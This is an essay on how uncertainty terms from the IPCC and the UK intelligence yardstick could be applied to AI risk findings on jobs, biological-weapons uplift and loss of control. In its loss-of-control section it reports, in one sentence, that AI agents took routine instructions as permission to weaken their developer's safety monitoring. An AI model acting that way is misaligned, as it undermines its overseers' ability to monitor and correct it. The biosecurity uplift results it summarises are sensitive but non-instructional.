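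In its last chapter, the panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons. It states that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. The panel gives the direction of the effect but not how sure it is of it, whereas an IPCC report would add a confidence level where possible.

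The panel gives economic forecasts the most numerical treatment. Conservative estimates of AI's contribution to productivity are under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, quoting a median of 1.2% a year by 2030 for the United States. It describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text but as total productivity growth in a footnote. A likelihood term would have been of little use until the panel settled which of these very different quantities it meant.

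According to that footnote, most of the experts' disagreement lay within the survey's scenarios, meaning that people who assumed the same progress in AI still expected different economic results. The panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets will absorb AI. Bengio and colleagues trace many of economists' disagreements to a different question, whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Both explanations could be right, because the first concerns growth by 2030 and the second concerns jobs and wages over a longer period. A rating of "low agreement" alone would omit both explanations, which a government would need when choosing which research to fund.

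### Developers who "cannot rule out" a danger

AI companies often express uncertainty by saying that they "cannot rule out" a danger. In 2025, several of them released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological or chemical weapons. The phrase can justify precautions, since a company can add safeguards without knowing how probable the harm is, but it gives readers little information about the risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that test results depend heavily on the examples and prompts chosen, so testers can seldom show with high confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A tester may therefore fail to rule out a danger because the model came close to having the ability or because the test was weak.

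Companies also sort models by whether they cross a risk threshold. The United Nations panel notes that developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. Two companies may mean different things when they say a model is below their threshold, much as two readers may interpret "unlikely" differently.

### The UK's probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts share a vocabulary called the probability yardstick. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains it, and PHIA standards require analysts to explain any other probability wording they use. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber security, used the yardstick in its AI assessments of January 2024 and May 2025. The ranges below come from the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025),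 and the examples come from the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

| Term | Approximate probability | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0–5% | Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (not used) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
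| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | More state and non-state groups gaining AI-enabled intrusion tools |
| Almost certain | 95% to below 100% | AI making parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient |

There are small gaps between the ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50% has no term for it and has to choose one for a higher or lower chance. The UK Government explains that analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It also chose the terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Budescu urged the IPCC to do the same in 2016, without success.

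The two systems use some of the same words with different meanings. An outcome with a 60% probability is "likely" to the NCSC but only "more likely than not" to the IPCC. At 90%, the IPCC can still use "likely", while the NCSC would write "highly likely". Many British government officials must read both kinds of report, and they cannot assume that a word means the same thing in both.

Analysts also rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, using a tool that covers the information behind a judgement, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. The IPCC's criteria, evidence and agreement, include no direct counterpart to volatility. Rating volatility seems well suited to AI, where a forecast can rest on good data and still go out of date within months, as the one for FrontierMath did. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining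 uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how analysts could reduce it. However, the NCSC published no confidence ratings with its 2025 assessment, so readers can see how probable it considers each development but not how confident it is in that judgement.

The assessment has other weaknesses. Five of its six key judgements contain "almost certainly", sometimes applied to claims that could hardly be wrong, such as that poor cyber security will increase opportunities for attackers. It also says "there is a risk" of developers putting speed ahead of security, although the yardstick is supposed to replace wording that only hints at a probability. The assessment shows the yardstick once, near the beginning, then uses its terms without the probabilities they stand for. Readers of IPCC reports often ignore a table presented that way.

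Even so, the defined terms make some of the judgements testable. In May 2025, the NCSC called it highly likely that AI would improve skilled attackers' ability to find and exploit zero-days (flaws that nobody has yet patched). Within a year, according to the United Nations panel, AI models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Defenders found these flaws in their own tests, so the results confirm that AI has the capability, but not that attackers have used it. With enough judgements of this kind, somebody could check whether outcomes that the NCSC calls "highly likely" happen 80 to 90% of the time.

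### A proposal to adopt the IPCC's terms

In 2024, AI safety researchers discussed a proposal to adopt all ten of the IPCC's likelihood terms, with their ranges, mainly for position papers and other writing aimed at the public. The rationale is that AI safety, like climate science, is controversial, and while some critics of each field argue in bad faith, many lay readers are honestly confused about what the researchers believe. Researchers already write "likely" in public documents, so they would do better to agree on what it means. The IPCC's definitions are an obvious choice because climate scientists have used them through decades of public argument.

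Long use does not show that readers understand the terms, though, and the 24-country survey suggests that most do not. The proposal also adopts only the likelihood scale, leaving out the confidence levels and with them the rule that authors need a sound basis before they state a likelihood.

The proposal's author raised a different doubt, that AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities too extreme for the IPCC's terms to distinguish. "Virtually certain" covers both 99% and 99.99%, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and 0.01%. If the outcome is human extinction, the expected number of deaths is a hundred times higher at 1% than at 0.01%. The suggested solution was to use numbers instead in such cases.

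Others in the discussion wanted writers to put the range or a single figure in brackets after each term, so no separate table would be needed. The experiments on IPCC sentences support this proposal. The author agreed that it was often an improvement and that plain numbers were usually best, and wanted standard terms only for when writers prefer words.

Someone else pointed to the UK yardstick, which many British officials already know. The author had considered a similar list of separate, roughly equal ranges but preferred the IPCC's overlapping ranges for discussing risk, reasoning that researchers more often want to say "at least 66%" than "between 56 and 70%".

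That argument holds only for probable outcomes, and most of the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about are improbable. The IPCC's terms for low probabilities all have ranges that start at zero. An author who believes that a disaster has at least a 10% chance, and probably not much more, has no IPCC term for it, because "unlikely" (0 to 33%) also covers negligible risks. On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%, which excludes them.

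### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

People who call for an "IPCC for AI" usually mean the institution, a standing body of scientists that assesses research for governments. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC and with older bodies, such as the UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, on funding, membership and ties to governments. Line-by-line approval commits the IPCC's 195 governments to the findings but slows the work and brings political bargaining into the text. The AI panel is to report every year, instead of every five to seven years like the IPCC, and its members stand apart from policymaking.

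Velasco and colleagues write that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged scientists from speaking openly about risks. They want panels to show where uncertainty calls for precaution, more research or adaptable policy, but they do not ask for defined uncertainty terms. They recommend that panels stay independent, draw on social science, local knowledge and private companies, and find new ways to handle the volume of evidence. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that the panel can give governments a shared basis of evidence only if it combines independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

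The IPCC's structure and its uncertainty terms do not depend on each other. The IPCC was founded in 1988 but gave its authors no common guidance on uncertainty until 2000, and the NCSC uses defined terms without anything like the IPCC's structure. The UN panel has full discretion over what it publishes, so its members could agree on a set of terms without the line-by-line negotiation that IPCC authors face. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

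## Applying the two scales to AI findings

If the UN panel adopted the IPCC's terms, its members would have to apply them consistently to subjects as different as jobs and biological weapons. IPCC authors have had the same guidance since 2010 and still disagree about what some of the ratings mean.

### How climate authors use the terms

The IPCC's 2019 special reports on land and on the oceans have about 11 uncertainty terms per page in their summaries for policymakers, up from about four in the Fourth Assessment. Over 90% are confidence levels. In the chapters, authors often rate evidence and agreement separately and report some findings with low confidence, but few of these ratings reach the summaries. In interviews, authors attributed this to limited space and to governments wanting to hear what scientists knew. Some teams had added the terms late in the writing, and some authors had accidentally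 used "likely" in its everyday sense.

A summary of AI risks that left out low-confidence findings would lose most of its statements about catastrophe, because the evidence for them is weak. The IPCC's 2010 guidance note allows such findings in areas of major concern, so leaving them out would be the writers' habit rather than a requirement.

The Fifth Assessment's volume on physical science shows less filtering. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 terms in it: 1,979 confidence levels and 1,212 likelihood terms. The average confidence was close to medium in both the chapters and the summaries. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues consider this tone too cautious, given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate. But the average doesn't show that the IPCC understated its main conclusions,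 because it gives a minor regional projection the same weight as the finding on what causes global warming and leaves out facts stated without a qualifier.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of experts who were contributing to the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very often, compared with 53% of social scientists. Only 12% of the experts declined to give a confidence level when evidence and agreement were both low, although the guidance in that case is to state only the evidence and agreement ratings.

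The experts also gave the probability range they thought each term expressed. When "likely" came with high confidence, 50% of their ranges fell inside the IPCC's 66 to 100%, but only 18% did when it came with medium confidence, as the ranges became wider and moved towards 50%. Although these experts help write the reports, many apparently treated the confidence level as information about the probability.

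### What "likely (medium confidence)" means

The authors interviewed about the special reports understood the two scales differently. One thought that "very likely" and "very high confidence" expressed similar trust in a finding, and that authors should use "very likely" when they had numbers. On that view, "likely (medium confidence)" grades the same claim twice. Most took likelihood to be the result of a model or statistical analysis, and confidence to be their own judgement of how far to trust that result. The phrase makes sense on this second view, but readers still don't learn how probable the authors themselves think the outcome is.

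Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, give a mathematical account of how the two scales combine. They start with the Fifth Assessment's findings on the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence) and "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C (medium confidence). If the first range has a probability of at least 66%, everything outside it has at most 34%, so warming above 6°C is at least "unlikely", with high confidence. That outcome now seems to have two ratings, this one and the original "very unlikely" with medium confidence.

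Helgeson and colleagues argue that the same evidence can support different probability ranges at different confidence levels, because confidence applies to the range and not to the outcome. In their model, each confidence level has its own set of probability distributions. The medium-confidence set contains only the most plausible distributions, and the high-confidence set adds some less plausible ones. The range for an outcome runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, so adding distributions can widen the range but never narrow it. For example, the same evidence might support "0 to 10%" with medium confidence and "0 to 33%" with high confidence. Authors can therefore gain confidence without new research by giving a less precise range.

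*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a reply to this proposal, argues that the distributions have no good source. They can't represent objective chances, because the spread in climate estimates mostly reflects incomplete knowledge. They could represent what the authors might reasonably believe given all the evidence, but scientists have rarely produced even one such distribution for a climate variable, and nobody has a principled way of ranking a whole set. The remaining option, ranking the distributions in published studies, would produce arbitrary ranges, because each study typically uses only part of the evidence and so its distribution doesn't represent anyone's overall belief.

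The objection is strong against the formal procedure, especially for AI, where researchers seldom have any distributions to rank. It is weaker against the basic trade-off, because a team can still say that it is fairly sure a probability is below 10% and very sure it is below 33%.

People also disagree about what kind of probability a likelihood term expresses. In frequentist statistics, probability describes how often a method would succeed over many repetitions. In Bayesian statistics, it is a degree of belief that changes with the evidence. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC mixes the two. For the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17°C and a frequentist one gave 0.92 to 1.30°C. The IPCC gave a "likely" range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, which covered both of these ranges and that of a third study.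 Dethier concludes that a likelihood only expresses how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best method available. Readers should therefore be very careful about using it in a cost-benefit calculation.

Dethier also suggests how to choose between the scales when a result has flaws that the statistics don't account for. If authors know that a flaw makes the result look too strong, they should lower the likelihood term. If they don't know which way it biases the result, they should add a confidence level.

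### Rating three AI findings

The table applies the 2010 note to AI's effect on employment, its help to novices who want to make biological weapons, and future loss of control over AI. Each topic needs several ratings because researchers understand some of its claims much better than others. No assessment body has issued these ratings, and another team could defend different ones.

| Finding | Rating |
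|---|---|
| AI has not so far caused a large fall in total employment | Medium confidence |
| AI will reduce total employment in the coming decades | Limited evidence, low agreement |
| Mid-2025 AI models less than tripled novices' success on a typical laboratory task | Very likely |
| AI makes novices more accurate at computer-based biology tasks | High confidence |
| AI substantially raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon | Limited evidence, low agreement |
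| Future AI systems will escape human control, with catastrophic results | Limited evidence, low agreement |

**Employment.** Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. This fits the Danish and American studies of overall employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employment could fall among young workers in some occupations without changing the total, because employers may have hired other people instead.

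Several national studies have similar findings, but they cover few countries and only a few years, so the evidence is medium. Agreement that there has been no large fall so far also seems at least medium, which supports medium confidence. These findings alone don't support a likelihood, because a study that finds no link doesn't give the probability that no link exists. A likelihood statement would also need to define "large" with a figure that the studies can rule out. Without one, it would repeat the fault that the 2010 review found in the IPCC's vague claims.

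The future effect could be positive or negative, depending on how capable AI becomes and whether it creates new work for people. In such cases, under the note, authors should describe the conditions for each direction and rate only evidence and agreement.

**Biological weapons.** The best laboratory evidence comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

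AI may still have made a difference. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

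These numbers can support likelihood terms, but only for claims about the trial's setting. The model gives a probability above 97% that AI less than tripled success on a typical task, which is "extremely likely" on the IPCC's scale. But Hong and colleagues added the pooled analysis after the trial, and doubts about the choice of model make values above its upper limit more probable than the model implies. Dethier's rule therefore calls for a weaker term, and "very likely" seems reasonable.

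The model also gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. That is "likely" on the IPCC scale, but the figure depends heavily on how the model combines very different tasks. A cautious team might write "likely (medium confidence)", although readers would learn more from the 85.5% figure and the range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The evidence that AI helps with computer-based work is much clearer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. AI models also do well working alone. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit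 that evaluates AI systems. High confidence seems justified that AI helps with this kind of work, though the size of the effect will vary with the task.

Making a weapon would take more than Hong and colleagues tested. They supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and the novices never had to combine the tasks into one project. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people rely too much on that barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

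Agreement may be growing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after respondents saw the trial's results. However, the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge and become overconfident. For now, "limited evidence, low agreement" fits the claim about weapons, so the claim gets no confidence level.

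**Loss of control.** Authors can state as fact that some of the relevant behaviour has already happened. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. These cases are far from a system that people can't stop, which would need enough ability to resist them, a reason to do so, and safeguards that failed. Researchers poorly understand the processes that could produce such a system and have no past cases to count. A finding about that outcome therefore falls under criterion A, where authors explain the governing factors and give no confidence level.

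Under the note, authors can take a probability distribution from a formal survey of experts, but they should have high confidence in it, and nobody can yet show that experts forecast this kind of event well. Authors could still report the survey's results as expert opinion. They could also separately rate how much damage an uncontrollable system would do, as the note recommends for severe outcomes that depend on an uncertain cause.

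The claims about weapons and about loss of control get the same label, although there are randomized trials on parts of the weapons process and nothing comparable for loss of control. Readers would have to read the explanation to learn this.

### Chains and extreme probabilities

Arguments about AI catastrophe usually have several steps, and a likelihood term that applies to every step may not apply to the conclusion. Suppose one step is "likely", with a probability of at least 66%, and the next is "likely" if the first happens. The probability of both is at least 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%. A third such step lowers the minimum to 29%. Even with four "very likely" steps, each at least 90%, the minimum is only about 66%. The true probability could be much higher than the minimum in each case.

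The second probability must also be conditional on the first step having happened. If the authors rated the two steps separately, each at 66%, the probability of both could be as low as 32%.

The same arithmetic applies when engineers argue that a system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. It had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They point out that the result depends on the argument's structure, because if several independent arguments support the same claim, one can fail and the conclusion can still hold.

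The 2024 proposal to use the IPCC's terms for AI had already acknowledged that the terms obscure differences between extreme probabilities. A 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", although they differ by a factor of 10,000. For an event that would kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million at the first probability and 8,000 at the second.

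The IPCC's scale can also make higher probabilities sound too reassuring. It would call a 12% chance of human extinction "unlikely". Some experts give estimates of about this size. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. If his figure is below 33%, "unlikely" is technically correct, but it leaves out the 10% lower limit, which is the alarming part of his estimate.

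An IPCC author could reply that the note recommends numbers over terms and encourages authors to report the tails, so an author who could defend a figure of 12% should state that figure.

This answers the complaint about wording, but few authors could defend such a figure to the note's standard. Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement about an event without precedent. Under the note, an assessment would probably describe the risk in words, rate the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, and give no probability of its own. It could still quote Hubinger's figure alongside other experts' estimates. Leaving out every number would hide that some people who work on the problem consider the risk far from negligible.

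### Evidence that ages and evidence that companies hold

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the AI models. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's result is still true of the models it tested, but it is now a weaker guide to what a novice could do with current AI.

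A traceable account can deal with much of this. It can record which models the researchers tested, when they tested them, whether the safety filters were on, and what new result would change the rating. Readers could then see that a "very likely" from 2025 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. They can't see this when someone quotes the rating without the account, so the date and the type of model should be part of the finding itself, as they are in the table above.

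Evidence that only a developer holds is harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for risky biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked these chats voluntarily. Outsiders can't tell from five published cases how many similar ones Anthropic missed, or how often such requests occur. Assessors who relied on the report could rate the evidence as limited and explain that they did so because the records belong to the company whose product is in question. IPCC authors mostly cite published research that a sceptical reader can look up. If an AI assessor read a company's records in confidence, readers would have to trust the assessor's description of them.
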